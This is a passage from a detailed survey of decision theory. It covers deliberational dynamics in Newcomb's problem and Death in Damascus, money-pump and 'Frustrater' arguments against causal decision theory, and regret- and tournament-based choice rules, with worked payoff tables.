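In his own solution, Huttegger drops the assumption that the gap depends on how certain the agent is. He argues that deliberation could just as well end in indecision, where the reasons for expecting the correlation to disappear would also apply. In his model the gap closes as deliberation goes on, whatever the agent is inclined to do. Her credence in the good state given one act and her credence in it given the other move towards each other, and stay equal once they meet. As this happens, she leans towards whichever act currently has the higher evidential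 expected utility.

Huttegger's model is continuous, but a version with separate rounds shows how it works. Suppose Mary starts evenly undecided, with a gap of 0.8 that halves each round, and uses the Nash rule with k = 10.

| Rounds completed | Gap | Lead of A alone over both | Credence that she will take both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 7 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 3 | 0.370 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.333 |
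| 3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.323 |
| 4 | 0.05 | −0.5 | 0.323 |
| 5 | 0.025 | −0.75 | 0.345 |
| 10 | 0.001 | −0.99 | 0.494 |
| 100 | 0 | −1 | 0.909 |

Mary leans towards taking A alone for three rounds, and then the acts tie. Skyrms's deliberator would stop there. Mary goes on thinking, because her act is still correlated with what is in the box and she may have more to learn. As this correlation weakens, taking both boxes becomes the better option, and she approaches certainty that she will take them. Huttegger adds that even if deliberation does pause at the tie, the slightest further loss of correlation starts it again.

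He shows that this happens from almost any starting point, and that the details of how the gap closes affect what she finally believes about the box but not which act she chooses. In his simplest model she ends up giving even odds that the money is in the box, but in other versions she can conclude that the box is empty.

For Mary, the gap only has to fall below 0.1. With Nozick's original sums, it has to fall below 0.001, because $1,000 is a thousandth of $1,000,000. An agent who still thought her choice was even slightly connected to the million would therefore take one box.

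Huttegger accepts that deliberation won't always bring her that far. She may believe that the predictor knows something about how she makes decisions that she can't discover by introspection. He says that she then doesn't see herself as acting with "integrity", meaning that she doesn't think her choice depends only on her credences, her utilities and the decision rule she accepts. He considers this position uncomfortable for anyone, including a causal decision theorist, who may then choose correctly for the wrong reasons.

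That seems too quick for most versions of Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor has correctly predicted the choices of 90% of people who deliberated as carefully as Mary and examined their motives as honestly. Those people presumably also felt that they fully understood their reasons. The predictor's record with them is evidence that introspection leaves the correlation largely intact, and Mary ignores that evidence if she lets the gap close anyway.

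### The same idea in Damascus

Khan applies Huttegger's model to Death in Damascus and finds that the details now matter a great deal. Let q₁ be the man's credence that Death will be in Aleppo given that he stays, and q₂ his credence that Death will be in Aleppo given that he flees. With survival worth 10 and the journey costing 1, the evidential expected utilities are

- staying: 10q₁
- fleeing: 9(1 − q₂) − q₂ = 9 − 10q₂.

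These are equal when q₁ + q₂ = 0.9. One can picture the man's state of mind as a point in a cube whose three dimensions are q₁, q₂ and his credence in fleeing. The points where q₁ + q₂ = 0.9 form what Khan calls the plane of indifference. The man leans towards staying above this plane and towards fleeing below it.

Khan suggests that the most plausible way for the correlation to fade is for q₁ and q₂ to move towards each other at the same speed and meet at their average. Their sum then stays constant, so the man can't cross the plane, and the side he starts on determines where he ends up. If he starts exactly on the plane, his credence in fleeing never changes. If Death is 99% reliable about both cities, q₁ is 0.01 and q₂ is 0.99. The sum is 1, and he becomes certain that he will stay. The same is true whenever Death is equally reliable about both cities. But if Death is 99% reliable about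 people who stay and only 85% reliable about people who flee, the sum is 0.86, and he becomes certain that he will flee.

Other ways of fading give other results. Suppose Death is 99% reliable again, but only q₂ changes, falling until it equals q₁ at 0.01. The man crosses the plane on the way, becomes almost sure that Death will be in Damascus, and flees. If only q₁ changes, rising to 0.99, he stays. Khan thinks changing only one would be hard to justify, because both of the man's starting credences reflect Death's reliability equally well.

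In Newcomb's problem, the acts tie when the difference between the two conditional credences has a certain value, which is 0.1 for Mary. If the difference between her credences shrinks to zero, it must pass that value, however it shrinks. In Damascus, the tie depends on a sum, which can stay the same while the difference shrinks to zero.

Khan asks whether an evidential deliberator could end up with the same credence in fleeing as a causal deliberator. Khan gives the causal deliberator's credence as 0.474, though the stated payoffs and 99% reliability make it about 0.449. With either figure, the two deliberators agree only if, when the correlation disappears, the evidential one has exactly that credence in fleeing and a credence of exactly 0.45 that Death is in Aleppo. Khan concludes that the metatickle defence has so far failed to reconcile evidential and causal decision theory.

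The comparison isn't quite even, though, because Khan's causal deliberator reaches his equilibrium by continuing to treat his choice as 99% reliable evidence of where Death is. If self-knowledge removes the correlation for an evidential deliberator, it should also remove it for a causal one. Both would then be 50% confident that Death is in Aleppo, staying would score 5 and fleeing 4, and both would stay. Neither would expect to regret it, because deciding to stay would no longer be evidence of where Death is. A causal decision theorist could welcome this as a way out of foreseeable regret, but it requires the man to think that Death has an even chance of being wrong about him, when Death is 99% reliable about everyone else.

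### Results that depend on exact numbers

Once the correlation is gone and the man's credence that Death is in Aleppo is exactly 0.45, every credence in fleeing from 0 to 1 is an equilibrium. Small changes remove this result. If the journey reduces his utility by 0.99 instead of 1, fleeing scores 4.51 against 4.5 for staying, and he becomes certain that he will flee. If it reduces his utility by 1.01, he becomes certain that he will stay. Khan notes that lines of equilibria like this one are generally also sensitive to small changes in the agent's rule.

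Mathematicians call a process structurally unstable if a tiny change in its equations can alter its overall pattern. Greg Lauro and Huttegger (2020), in *Structural Stability in Causal Decision Theory*, take structural instability as a sign that a decision problem leaves some qualitative features of rational deliberation undetermined. They conclude that structural instability and decision instability together undermine Hare and Hedden's argument against causal decision theory.

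There is good reason to be wary of objections that rely on structurally unstable cases. Nobody's credences and utilities are precise to several decimal places, so if a theory's verdict holds only at one exact value, it is doubtful that anyone's intuitions are about that case rather than its neighbours. But a theory of rational choice is supposed to be correct in every possible case, and unstable cases are possible. An objector can also stipulate that two options are exactly alike, and people seem to understand such a case perfectly well.

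This defence does not help with the main difficulties for causal decision theory, because they remain when the payoffs change slightly. If the journey to Aleppo reduces the man's payoff by 1.1 instead of 1, his equilibrium credence in fleeing falls from 0.449 to 0.444, and he still regrets whichever city he chooses. If the helpful predictor's prize on the right is worth 12.1 instead of 12, the dividing line falls from 0.443 to about 0.441, and an agent who starts below it still goes left.

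## Arguments that unstable choosers lose money or safety (2012–2026)

Joyce thinks the assassin in Murder Lesion can be rational even though she will regret whatever she does. His view would be harder to accept if people who chose as he allows died or lost money when they could easily have avoided it. Several critics have designed cases in which this seems to happen, mostly by adding a modest, safe option to an unstable decision. Causal decision theory never ranks the safe option first, whatever the agent believes she will do.

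### Refusing to buy a coin

The man in Damascus has a better chance of surviving if he tosses a coin that Death can't predict, and causal decision theory lets him do so when the coin is free. Arif Ahmed's "Dicing with Death" (2014) asks whether he should pay for one. In *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2017), Soares and Levinstein suppose that survival is worth $1,000 to the man and the journey costs nothing. If he chooses a city himself, Death is certain to be there. He can instead pay $1 to let a fair coin choose. Death can foresee that he will buy the coin but not how it will land, so he has an even chance of surviving. Buying the coin is therefore worth $499 on average, while choosing for himself is worth nothing.

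Causal decision theory nevertheless advises against buying. If p is the man's credence that Death is in Damascus, the scores are

- staying: 1,000(1 − p)
- fleeing: 1,000p
- buying the coin: 500 − 1 = 499.

The scores for staying and fleeing add up to 1,000, so one of them is always at least 500. Deliberation doesn't help, because at equilibrium p is 0.5 and both cities score 500. Schwarz points out in the blog post *Dicing with death* that a man who is evenly split between the two options is already 50% confident that he would survive if he stayed, and just as confident that he would survive if he fled. A coin that gives him an even chance of survival therefore doesn't improve his prospects as he sees them.

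Lu (2018), in *On Dicing with Death*, defends causal decision theory against the case and notes that Death's predictive power is unrealistic, as in many alleged counterexamples. But the argument only requires Death to be right more than 50.1% of the time. If he were right about 60% of the people who choose for themselves, they would average $400, well below $499. The scores for staying and fleeing would still add up to 1,000, so the man would still refuse the coin.

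A causal decision theorist can reply that the coin doesn't change where Death is. At equilibrium the man thinks he would have an even chance of surviving if he stayed, so he would waste a dollar by buying another even chance. This reply is correct but incomplete, because he also knows that if he does stay, he will die. The theory evaluates staying by the even chance, but most people who would buy the coin are thinking of the certain death.

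Soares and Levinstein use the case to support functional decision theory, in which an agent asks what would happen if her decision procedure had a different output. They suppose that Death makes his predictions by running a copy of the man's procedure. If its output were "stay", Death would be in Damascus, so staying is worth 0 and the coin is worth 499. Evidential decision theory also recommends the coin, but Soares and Levinstein think it does so for the wrong reason, because it doesn't distinguish this kind of dependence from correlation. In another case, a homeowner gets a letter from an honest and accurate predictor who knows whether she has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. He sent it only because exactly one of these is true: she has no termites and will pay him $1,000, or she has termites and won't pay. Paying is evidence that she has no termites, so an evidential decision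 theorist pays, even though paying doesn't get rid of termites. Functional and causal decision theorists don't pay.

They also describe a case in which their theory recommends an act that causal decision theory must forbid. The man can now climb Mount Olympus for $1,001, and if he dies there he gets to talk with the gods, which is worth $1,501 to him.

| | Death in Damascus | Death in Aleppo | Death on Olympus |
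|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Flee to Aleppo | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Climb Olympus | −1 | −1 | 500 |

Climbing is worse than either alternative in every column, so no standard causal theory permits it. With a perfect predictor, though, climbers get 500 and everyone else gets 0. I doubt this will persuade anyone who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because a climber could have had 1,000 by going anywhere else, just as someone who takes one box could have had the extra dollar. Functional decision theory also needs an account of what would be true if a mathematical function had a different output from its actual one. Its developers acknowledge this need, and nobody has a full theory of it.

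### The envelope that nobody takes

Spencer and Wells's argument in *Why Take Both Boxes?* (2017) is harder for a causal decision theorist to dismiss, because they agree that one should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. In their case, called the Frustrater, an agent can take box A, box B or an envelope containing $40. A reliable predictor has divided $100 between the boxes based on what he expected her to take.

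| | Predicted A | Predicted B | Predicted envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take A | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Take B | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Take the envelope | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The boxes contain $100 between them whatever the predictor expected, so their scores always add up to 100 and at least one box scores 50 or more. A causal decision theorist therefore never takes the envelope. Yet if the predictor is right more than 60% of the time, people who take a box average less than the $40 in the envelope. Spencer and Wells think it is plainly rational to take the envelope.

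They explain this by arguing that a theory has to offer guidance the agent can use. They imagine a firefighter who has worked out the causal expected utility of entering a burning building by each of three doors, but has lost her notes. She remembers that the middle door scores 9, and that one of the others scores 10 and the other 0, but not which is which. She should take the middle door, even though she knows that another door scores higher. The agent in the Frustrater has forgotten nothing, and can always work out which box currently scores higher. But choosing that box would give her strong evidence that it is empty.

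Deliberation makes things worse here. When the agent leans towards box A, box B looks better, and vice versa. When she leans towards the envelope, she becomes more confident that each box contains $50. Her credence that she will take the envelope falls until it reaches 0. At equilibrium she is evenly divided between the boxes, which score 50 each.

In *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, Solomon (2025) replies that all this assumes the agent is neutral about risk. The envelope is a sure thing, and taking a box is a gamble. Many people who would turn down such a gamble do so because each extra dollar matters less to them, but reading the figures in the table as utilities removes that reason. Solomon means a more controversial attitude, aversion to risk in utility itself. Lara Buchak's theory allows this by letting an agent reduce the weight she gives to the chance of doing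 better than the worst outcome.

Suppose the agent has credence 0.5 that the predictor expected the envelope and 0.25 for each box. Box A then has a 0.75 chance of paying at least 50 and a 0.25 chance of paying 100. A risk-neutral agent scores it at 50 × 0.75 + 50 × 0.25 = 50. If she squares each chance, as one kind of risk-averse agent does, she scores it at

50 × 0.75² + 50 × 0.25² = 31.25,

and box B gets the same score. The envelope scores 40, so she takes it. Solomon concludes that the case gives causal decision theorists no new problem. They can accept that risk aversion is rational and allow the agent to take the envelope, or they can explain away the intuition in whatever way they already explain away risk aversion elsewhere.

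Risk aversion changes the agent's ranking but doesn't make it stable. As she becomes more confident that she will take the envelope, the boxes look like safer bets, and if she is certain, each box looks like a guaranteed 50. Suppose the predictor is perfect, her credence that she will take the envelope is e, and she divides the rest equally between the boxes. Each box then scores 25(1 + e²), which equals the envelope's 40 when e is about 0.775. At that point all three options tie, so if she is free to pick, she may still take an empty box. Solomon accepts that risk aversion makes the envelope permissible but doesn't always require it.

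The reply also depends on the amounts. If the boxes contain $200 between them, the same risk-averse agent scores at least one box at 50 or more whatever her credences are, so she never takes the envelope. If the predictor is perfect, she still gets nothing. Risk aversion can't help the man in Damascus either, because one of the cities always offers him at least as good a chance of survival as the coin does, and costs a dollar less. Solomon admits that risk aversion doesn't account for every case of this kind, and thinks it would be suspicious if it did.

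Rhys Borchert questions whether the agent should have precise credences about the boxes. The agent's evidence tells her how likely each prediction is given each act, but may not tell her how likely each prediction is unconditionally. If it doesn't, taking the envelope might be permissible, because some box beats it on any precise credences but neither box beats it on all of them. Borchert thinks the same considerations apply to Ahmed's case and to a similar one about a seller of boxes. However, in *Newcomb, Frustrated*, Borchert and Spencer combine the Frustrater with Newcomb's problem to show how hard it is to defend taking the envelope in the Frustrater and both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

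### The box seller

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer 2021) describes a way to profit from this kind of agent. A seller offers a buyer two boxes at $1 each, and he may buy one or neither. Yesterday she put $3 in each box that she expected him not to buy. They both think her prediction is 75% likely to be right. A box he buys therefore has a 25% chance of containing $3, which makes it worth 75 cents on average, so he loses an average of 25 cents when he could have lost nothing by buying neither.

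Under causal decision theory, he should buy a box. The seller can't have expected him to buy both boxes, so at least one of them contains $3. His credences that each box is full must then add up to at least 1, so one is at least 0.5. By his estimate, that box is worth at least $1.50, which is 50 cents more than it costs.

Deliberating to equilibrium doesn't stop him from buying. Suppose that whenever he buys a box and the seller's prediction was wrong, she had expected him to buy the other box. If he is certain to buy and evenly divided between the boxes, his credence that each is full is 0.5, so buying either one has a causal expected value of 50 cents and walking away has a value of 0. This is an equilibrium, and leaning towards walking away doesn't get him out of it, because that makes it more likely that both boxes are full. He therefore buys even after taking into account everything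 he can learn from his own deliberation, as Joyce asks.

Oesterheld and Conitzer recognise that a causal decision theorist may reject how they calculate the average loss, since the two sides disagree about which expectations matter. So they add a step that makes the loss certain. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to call off the sale for 20 cents. The buyer knows that he will otherwise buy a box on Tuesday, and because he treats that purchase like any other future event, he expects to lose 25 cents on it. He pays the 20 cents, though he could have refused both offers and kept all his money. An evidential decision theorist who knew that he would follow causal decision theory on Tuesday would also pay, which suggests that the problem lies in Tuesday's choice.

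On Monday, the buyer values his predicted purchase at −25 cents, but if he could choose a box then and there, he would value it at 50 cents or more. A causal decision theorist can consistently reply that the first value concerns what will happen and the second concerns what to do, but this means paying to avoid a choice he would endorse. Ahmed's *Frustration and Delay* relies on the same difference. An agent can choose between two boxes now, one of which contains $1,000,000, or take a free $1,000 and choose in five minutes. A brain scan has already determined which box she will end up with. She turns down the $1,000 because at least one box looks worth half a million dollars to her now, whereas she expects the one she takes later to be empty.

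The best defence of the buyer is that he can make himself unpredictable. If he tosses a coin that the seller can't foresee, she is right only half the time, and he makes an average of 50 cents. Oesterheld and Conitzer have several answers:

- The seller needs only a slight edge. If she guesses correctly 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in the box she expects him to leave. He then loses about 5 cents on average, while one of the boxes always looks worth at least $1.05.
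- People are bad at being unpredictable. They cite an online program for playing rock-paper-scissors that had reportedly won 61% more often than it lost in about 2.2 million rounds.
- Causal decision theory at most permits the coin. When the boxes tie, tossing ties with them, so a buyer who always breaks ties alphabetically follows the theory too.
- The seller could watch for randomising and empty the boxes if she sees it. Tossing a coin would then cause the buyer to lose, and he would go back to choosing for himself.

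Risk aversion isn't a reliable defence either. The agent who squares her chances would refuse the original offer when evenly divided between the boxes, but a seller who is right 90% of the time can afford to put $9 in the boxes. She would then value one of the boxes at $1.25 or more after subtracting its price, and would lose an average of 10 cents by buying it.

### Newcomb insurance

In *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), Ahmed uses a two-stage problem to challenge a popular argument for taking both boxes, that someone who takes one box could have done better. Neal (2026) sets out the payoffs in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*. The agent takes either an opaque box alone or both that box and an empty transparent one. The opaque box contains $100 if the predictor expected her to take it alone, and nothing otherwise. Before opening it, she must bet on whether the predictor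 was right. Betting that he was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that he was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

| | Predicted one box | Predicted two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one, bet he was right | 125 | −75 |
| Take one, bet he was wrong | 75 | 75 |
| Take two, bet he was right | 25 | 25 |
| Take two, bet he was wrong | 175 | −25 |

Suppose the predictor is 80% reliable. Once the agent has taken one box or two, betting that he was right is worth 0.8 × 25 − 0.2 × 75 = 5, and betting that he was wrong is worth −5, so she bets that he was right. But whatever he predicted, she would have ended up with exactly $50 more by taking the other number of boxes and betting that he was wrong. A causal decision theorist who decides one stage at a time could therefore have done better. The same is true of an evidential decision theorist, who takes one box, bets that the predictor was right, and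 averages $85. Ahmed grants this, because he only wants to show that the complaint doesn't favour causal decision theory.

Neal thinks the problem can't arise as described, because an agent who compares whole plans will find her decision unstable. She rules out the two plans that end with betting that the predictor was right. Of the others, taking one box pays $75 for certain, and taking two scores 200p − 25, where p is her credence that he expected her to take one. If she decides to take two, p falls to 0.2 and that plan scores 15. If she decides to take one, p rises to 0.8 and taking two scores 135. (Neal's text gives $75 as the payoff for taking two when the predictor expected it, but his table correctly has −$25.)

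To see what such an agent would do, Neal gives her a button that switches her provisional choice between one box and two, and a timer that will make the choice final at a moment she can't predict. She keeps pressing the button because each choice makes the other look better, so her final choice is effectively random. If she is equally likely to end up with either option, whatever the prediction, the predictor has only a 50% chance of being right, and she has no reason to be 80% confident in him. He could do better only by simulating her thoughts in detail.

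In that case, Neal argues, the agent can't tell whether she is the person or the simulation if an accurate simulation would be conscious. If she is the simulation, her choice causes the prediction. Neal concludes that taking one box and betting that the predictor was right is then the only ratifiable plan of the four, and that causal and evidential decision theory both recommend it.

Neal's argument works best against an agent who dithers between whole plans. It is less effective against one who foresees that she will bet on the predictor being right whatever she takes. Taking two boxes then gets her 25 whatever he expected, while taking one gets her 125 if he expected one and −75 if he expected two. Leaning towards either choice therefore makes it look better, so she doesn't dither, and a predictor could do well by finding out which way she leans at the start. Neal doubts that she would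 let a first impression decide, but she could, and she would then follow a dominated plan.

He also suggests that his argument might extend to the box seller. That seems harder, because a buyer who can't settle on a box needn't choose perfectly at random, and the seller profits from any regularity in the buyer's choices. The players in the rock-paper-scissors games were predictable even though they presumably wanted not to be.

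### Elga's two bets

In "Confessions of a Causal Decision Theorist" (2022), Adam Elga develops an argument of Ahmed's about deterministic laws. Fusco's "Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist" (2023) explains the argument using two bets that an agent makes by raising her hand or not. The agent is very confident in D, a deterministic theory of the laws of nature. In the first problem, raising her hand wins a prize if D is true, and not raising it wins the same prize if D is false, so she should raise it. In the second, she gets $1,000,000 if H is true, where H describes a past state of the world that would, according to D, lead her to raise her hand. She also gets $1,000 for not raising it, whether or not H is true. A causal decision theorist keeps her hand down because she can't affect the past.

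Elga proves that no single way of supposing that the agent performs each act supports both choices. If she raises her hand and D is true, H must be true, so H is at least as likely as D on the supposition that she raises it. If she keeps her hand down and H is true, D must be false, so H is at most as likely as not-D on the supposition that she keeps it down. To favour raising her hand in the first problem, she must think D is more likely if she raises it than not-D is if she keeps it down. H must then be more likely if she raises her hand than if she keeps it down. That makes raising it the better bet in the second problem too, as long as the bonus for keeping it down is small enough.

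Fusco replies that the proof applies both suppositions to the same initial credences in both problems. In Skyrms's model, an agent's credences depend on how inclined she is towards each act. She becomes more confident that the past was one that led her to raise her hand as she comes to expect to raise it, and less confident as she comes to expect to keep it down. The two problems incline her towards different acts, so Fusco argues that a causal decision theorist needn't bring the same credences to both. This dependence makes decisions unstable in Damascus, but here it helps defend the theory, though it can't help someone who has to judge both bets before she starts deliberating about either.

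### What a predictable loss proves

The charge that causal decision theorists end up poorer began with Newcomb's problem, and Arntzenius tried to make the same charge against evidential decision theorists. In his example, Mary, who reasons evidentially, is told before each game whether she will win her bet. She always backs the Red Sox and loses money. A causal decision theorist who ignored the announcements would back the Yankees and make money.

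Ahmed and Huw Price answered in 2012 that the example is subtly incoherent and that it averages over the wrong set of bets. The second objection has force because, among people who hear that they will win, those who back the Red Sox do $1 better than those who back the Yankees, and the same is true among people who hear that they will lose. The Yankees backer does better overall only because nine times out of ten he hears that he will win, while Mary hears this one time in ten.

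This is much like what causal decision theorists say about Newcomb's problem, where people who take one box do well because they mostly face a full one. Each side attributes the average it dislikes to unequal opportunities. Arntzenius gives another example against relying on averages alone. Suppose Mary can see into both boxes before choosing, and the predictor fills box A only for people who would take it alone even then. Causal and evidential decision theorists both find A empty, take both boxes and get $1. People who leave the visible dollar behind get $10, but Arntzenius thinks it would be absurd to call them more rational.

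Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that any theory can do badly in a situation designed to punish people for following it, but they think it is worse to lose money when one could have declined. The buyer does this by paying for a box, whereas Mary has to bet on one team or the other. If she could decline, she would do so whenever the predictor told her that any bet she made would lose.

The appeal to unequal opportunities is also less convincing in these cases than in Mary's, where someone who takes both boxes and gets $1 would have got nothing by taking A alone. Someone who finds an empty box in the Frustrater could have had the $40, and a buyer whose box is empty could have kept his dollar.

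A causal decision theorist can answer that the cautious choosers missed out too. If the predictor is perfect, someone who takes the envelope could have had $50 from either box, and someone who refuses to buy could have made $2. Everyone in these cases could therefore have done better, but some by more than others. In the Frustrater, someone who takes a box misses out on $100, compared with $10 for someone who takes the envelope.

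## Rules that compare how much each act would be regretted (2007–2022)

In the Frustrater, someone who takes the envelope has less to regret than someone who takes an empty box. Several philosophers have based theories of choice on comparisons like this. They think an agent who will regret whatever she does should compare the sizes of the regrets instead of deliberating until her options tie.

If Johnny decides to push the button that kills all psychopaths, he will think his decision 89 units worse than the alternative, but if he decides to refrain, he will think it only 10 units worse. So on this view he should refrain, as Egan thought.

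Let margin(A, B) be the amount by which act A beats act B according to someone who has decided on A:

margin(A, B) = CU_A(A) − CU_A(B).

A negative margin measures regret. Johnny's margins are −89 for pushing and −10 for refraining. An act is ratifiable if it has no negative margins, so Harper's ratifiability test depends on whether an agent would regret an act but not on how much.

### Why a ratifiability test is not enough

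*Rational Monism and Rational Pluralism* (Spencer 2019) sets out a simpler theory that keeps the ratifiability test. The agent chooses the ratifiable act with the highest evidential expected utility or, if no act is ratifiable, the act with the highest evidential expected utility overall. Under this theory, Johnny refrains, because 0 is better than −89. Mary takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and the agent in the Frustrater takes the envelope.

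The theory fails in Anil Gupta's case about cigars and cigarettes, in which not smoking is the only ratifiable act. The figures below are illustrative, and I assume that people always act on their inclination.

| | Inclined to cigars | Inclined to cigarettes | Inclined not to smoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke cigars | 9 | 10 | 0 |
| Smoke cigarettes | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Don't smoke | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The theory recommends not smoking, even though this is worth only 1 to someone who chooses it and either kind of smoking is worth 9. The ratifiability test excludes smoking because it would be regretted, whether the regret is 1, as it is here, or 1,000.

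Joyce answered that not smoking already has a low causal expected utility. Suppose the agent is 95% confident that she will smoke and thinks cigars and cigarettes equally likely. Each kind of smoking then scores 0.475 × 9 + 0.475 × 10, or about 9.03, and not smoking scores 0.05. But this answer depends on what she expects to do. If she is more than about 90.5% confident that she won't smoke, not smoking scores highest, and deliberation will only increase that confidence.

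Egan concluded that no kind of ratifiability test would give the right answer in all of his cases, but others have tried to design one. In *Back to ratificationism?*, Schwarz tentatively suggests counting states of indecision as options. The agent then chooses the ratifiable option with the highest expected utility given that she chooses it. In the smoking case, being evenly torn between cigars and cigarettes is ratifiable and worth 9.5, which is better than not smoking. Schwarz himself asks what the agent should do if someone will punish her for being undecided. Under this suggestion, Johnny also ends up in Arntzenius's equilibrium again, about 10% confident that he will push, so the suggestion can't explain why he should simply refrain.

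### Wedgwood's benchmark

Wedgwood starts from the idea that a rational choice should depend only on how the available acts compare within each state, and not on how good one state is compared with another, since the agent can't choose between states. Mary should therefore ignore that a full box is better than an empty one. But Wedgwood agrees with evidential decision theorists that the agent should use her credences in the states conditional on each act.

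As Schwarz explains in *Some counterexamples to the Benchmark Theory*, Wedgwood's theory measures an act's value in each state relative to the average value of all the available acts in that state. If b_K is this average, or benchmark, for state K, then

B(A) = Σ Cr(K | A) × (EU_K(A) − b_K), summed over causal states K.

The agent should choose an act with the highest B. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is always 0.5 above the average and taking A alone is always 0.5 below it, so Mary takes both.

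In Johnny's case, the average is −50 if he is a psychopath and 5 if he isn't. The table shows how far each act's value is above or below the average.

| | Johnny is a psychopath | Johnny is not a psychopath |
|---|---|---|
| Push | −50 | 5 |
| Don't push | 50 | −5 |

Pushing scores 0.9 × (−50) + 0.1 × 5 = −44.5, and not pushing scores 0 × 50 + 1 × (−5) = −5, so he shouldn't push. These scores are half of his margins of −89 and −10, as they are in any choice between two acts, because each act differs from the average of the two by half as much as it differs from the other act.

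With more than two acts, the average depends on what else is available, which is the source of an objection that R. A. Briggs and Robert Bassett pressed against the theory. Suppose Johnny has nine buttons in front of him instead of one. They all do the same thing, and pushing any of them is just as strong a sign that he is a psychopath. There are now ten acts, and their average is −90 if he is a psychopath and 9 if he isn't. The new scores are

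- pushing any one button: 0.9 × (−10) + 0.1 × 1 = −8.9
- pushing none: 0 × 90 + 1 × (−9) = −9.

Benchmark theory now recommends pushing a button, although the extra buttons only duplicate an option Johnny already had. The nine copies of pushing bring the average closer to the value of pushing and further from the value of refraining.

A defender could count identical buttons as one act, but adding a different act can have the same effect. Suppose Johnny has the original button and another one that would kill psychopaths more painfully. Pushing the new button is worth −200 if he is a psychopath and 11 if he isn't. The average value of his options is now −100 if he is a psychopath and 7 if he isn't. Pushing the original button scores 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 and refraining scores −7. If pushing the new button is equally strong evidence that he is a psychopath, it scores −89.6, so under the rule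 he should push the original button. It is hard to see why adding a much more dangerous button should make pushing the first one reasonable.

Spencer objects to benchmark theory with a version of Skyrms's shell game. The payoffs match those in the smoking table, except that the only ratifiable act is worth 5 instead of 1 to someone who chooses it. That act beats the average by 3.33, while the others beat the average by only 2.67, so benchmark theory recommends taking $5 when the agent could have had $9. With the original figure of 1, the theory recommends smoking, so it avoids the more extreme result of taking $1 when she could have had $9.

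### Comparing acts two at a time

One can avoid averaging by comparing acts in pairs. Gallow, in *The Causal Decision Theorist’s Guide to Managing the News*, describes a theory of this kind by David James Barnett, which Barnett later published as "Graded Ratifiability" (2022). For any acts A and B, let

N(A, B) = margin(A, B) − margin(B, A).

According to Barnett, an agent should prefer A to B if N(A, B) is positive, and be indifferent between them if it is 0. For Johnny, N(refrain, push) = −10 − (−89) = 79, so he should refrain. Extra buttons make no difference, because he compares each one separately with refraining.

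In Death in Damascus, with Khan's payoffs and 99% reliability, the margins are −8.8 for staying and −10.8 for fleeing, so the man stays. When a helpful predictor has left a prize on the left or the right, both margins are positive, 7.8 for left and 9.8 for right, so the agent goes right, whichever way she first expected to go. In Newcomb's problem, the margins are 1 for taking both boxes and −1 for taking only box A.

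Positive margins also matter in Gupta's smoking case. Someone who decides not to smoke thinks not smoking is 1 better than cigars, while someone who decides on cigars thinks cigars are 9 better than not smoking. The agent therefore prefers cigars to not smoking by 8. According to Spencer, an earlier manuscript of Gallow's considered only the largest regret an agent would have about each act. That rule recommends not smoking, since a ratifiable act always has a regret of 0. Comparing margins avoids this result because it counts both how much better and how much worse an act is than its rival.

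The problem with pairwise comparisons is that they can form a cycle. In Gallow's example, an agent must choose one of three boxes. A predictor has put money in one of them, depending on which box he expected the agent to choose.

| | Predicted P | Predicted Q | Predicted R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take P | 0 | 150 | 0 |
| Take Q | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Take R | 50 | 0 | 0 |

The predictor is 80% reliable, and the two wrong predictions are equally likely. Someone who takes P expects it to be worth 15, with Q worth 10 and R worth 40. Someone who takes Q expects P to be worth 120, Q 10 and R 5. Someone who takes R expects P to be worth 15, Q 80 and R 5. The comparisons are

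- P over Q: 5 − (−110) = 115
- Q over R: 5 − (−75) = 80
- R over P: −10 − (−25) = 15.

On Barnett's theory, the agent should prefer P to Q, Q to R, and R to P. Gallow reports that Barnett recognises this consequence. An agent with these preferences has no best option, because for each box there is another she prefers. Gallow thinks such preferences are irrational, and is inclined to think that nobody can really have them.

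### Gallow's rule for breaking cycles

Gallow treats each comparison as a reason whose strength is the size of N. The agent lists these reasons from strongest to weakest and works down the list, accepting each one unless it would complete a cycle with those already accepted. In the example, she prefers P to Q and Q to R, discards her weak reason for preferring R to P, and takes P. The method comes from a voting system that Nicolaus Tideman designed, in which the strength of a comparison is the size of one candidate's majority over another.

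If the reasons are equally strong, the order in which the agent lists them can determine what she chooses. Suppose the prize is always $100 instead of $50, $100 or $150. Each of the three comparisons then has a strength of 70, and any of them could come last and be discarded. Gallow permits any act that ranks first under at least one suitable ordering of the tied reasons, so all three boxes are permissible here.

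Gallow proves that adding a duplicate of an act never changes whether another act is permissible, so nine identical buttons are no problem for the rule. He also points out that duplicates can change what ordinary causal decision theory recommends. Suppose a fairy godmother has left cake in Aleppo or Damascus, whichever she predicted you would choose. Her predictions are correct for 90% of the people who go to Damascus and 60% of those who go to Aleppo. Aleppo scores higher only if you are more than 80% confident that you will go there. If there is one road to each city and you start with equal credences, the theory recommends Damascus. If five equally good roads lead to Aleppo and you give each road the same credence, you are 5/6 confident that you will go there, so the theory recommends Aleppo. A causal decision theorist can reply that you don't have to give each road the same credence.

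Abelard Podgorski's *Tournament decision theory* (2022) also treats a decision as a series of contests between pairs of acts. Podgorski thinks causal decision theory goes wrong because an agent's decision can affect the credences she uses to evaluate her options. He argues that the same kind of dependence also causes problems outside decision theory. With two acts, his theory agrees with Barnett's and Gallow's, so refraining wins Johnny's only contest. With more acts, the verdict depends on how the results of the contests are combined. In the example with P, Q and R, each box wins one contest and loses one, so counting wins can't separate them, but Gallow's rule can because it depends on the size of each win.

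### When a dominated act comes out on top

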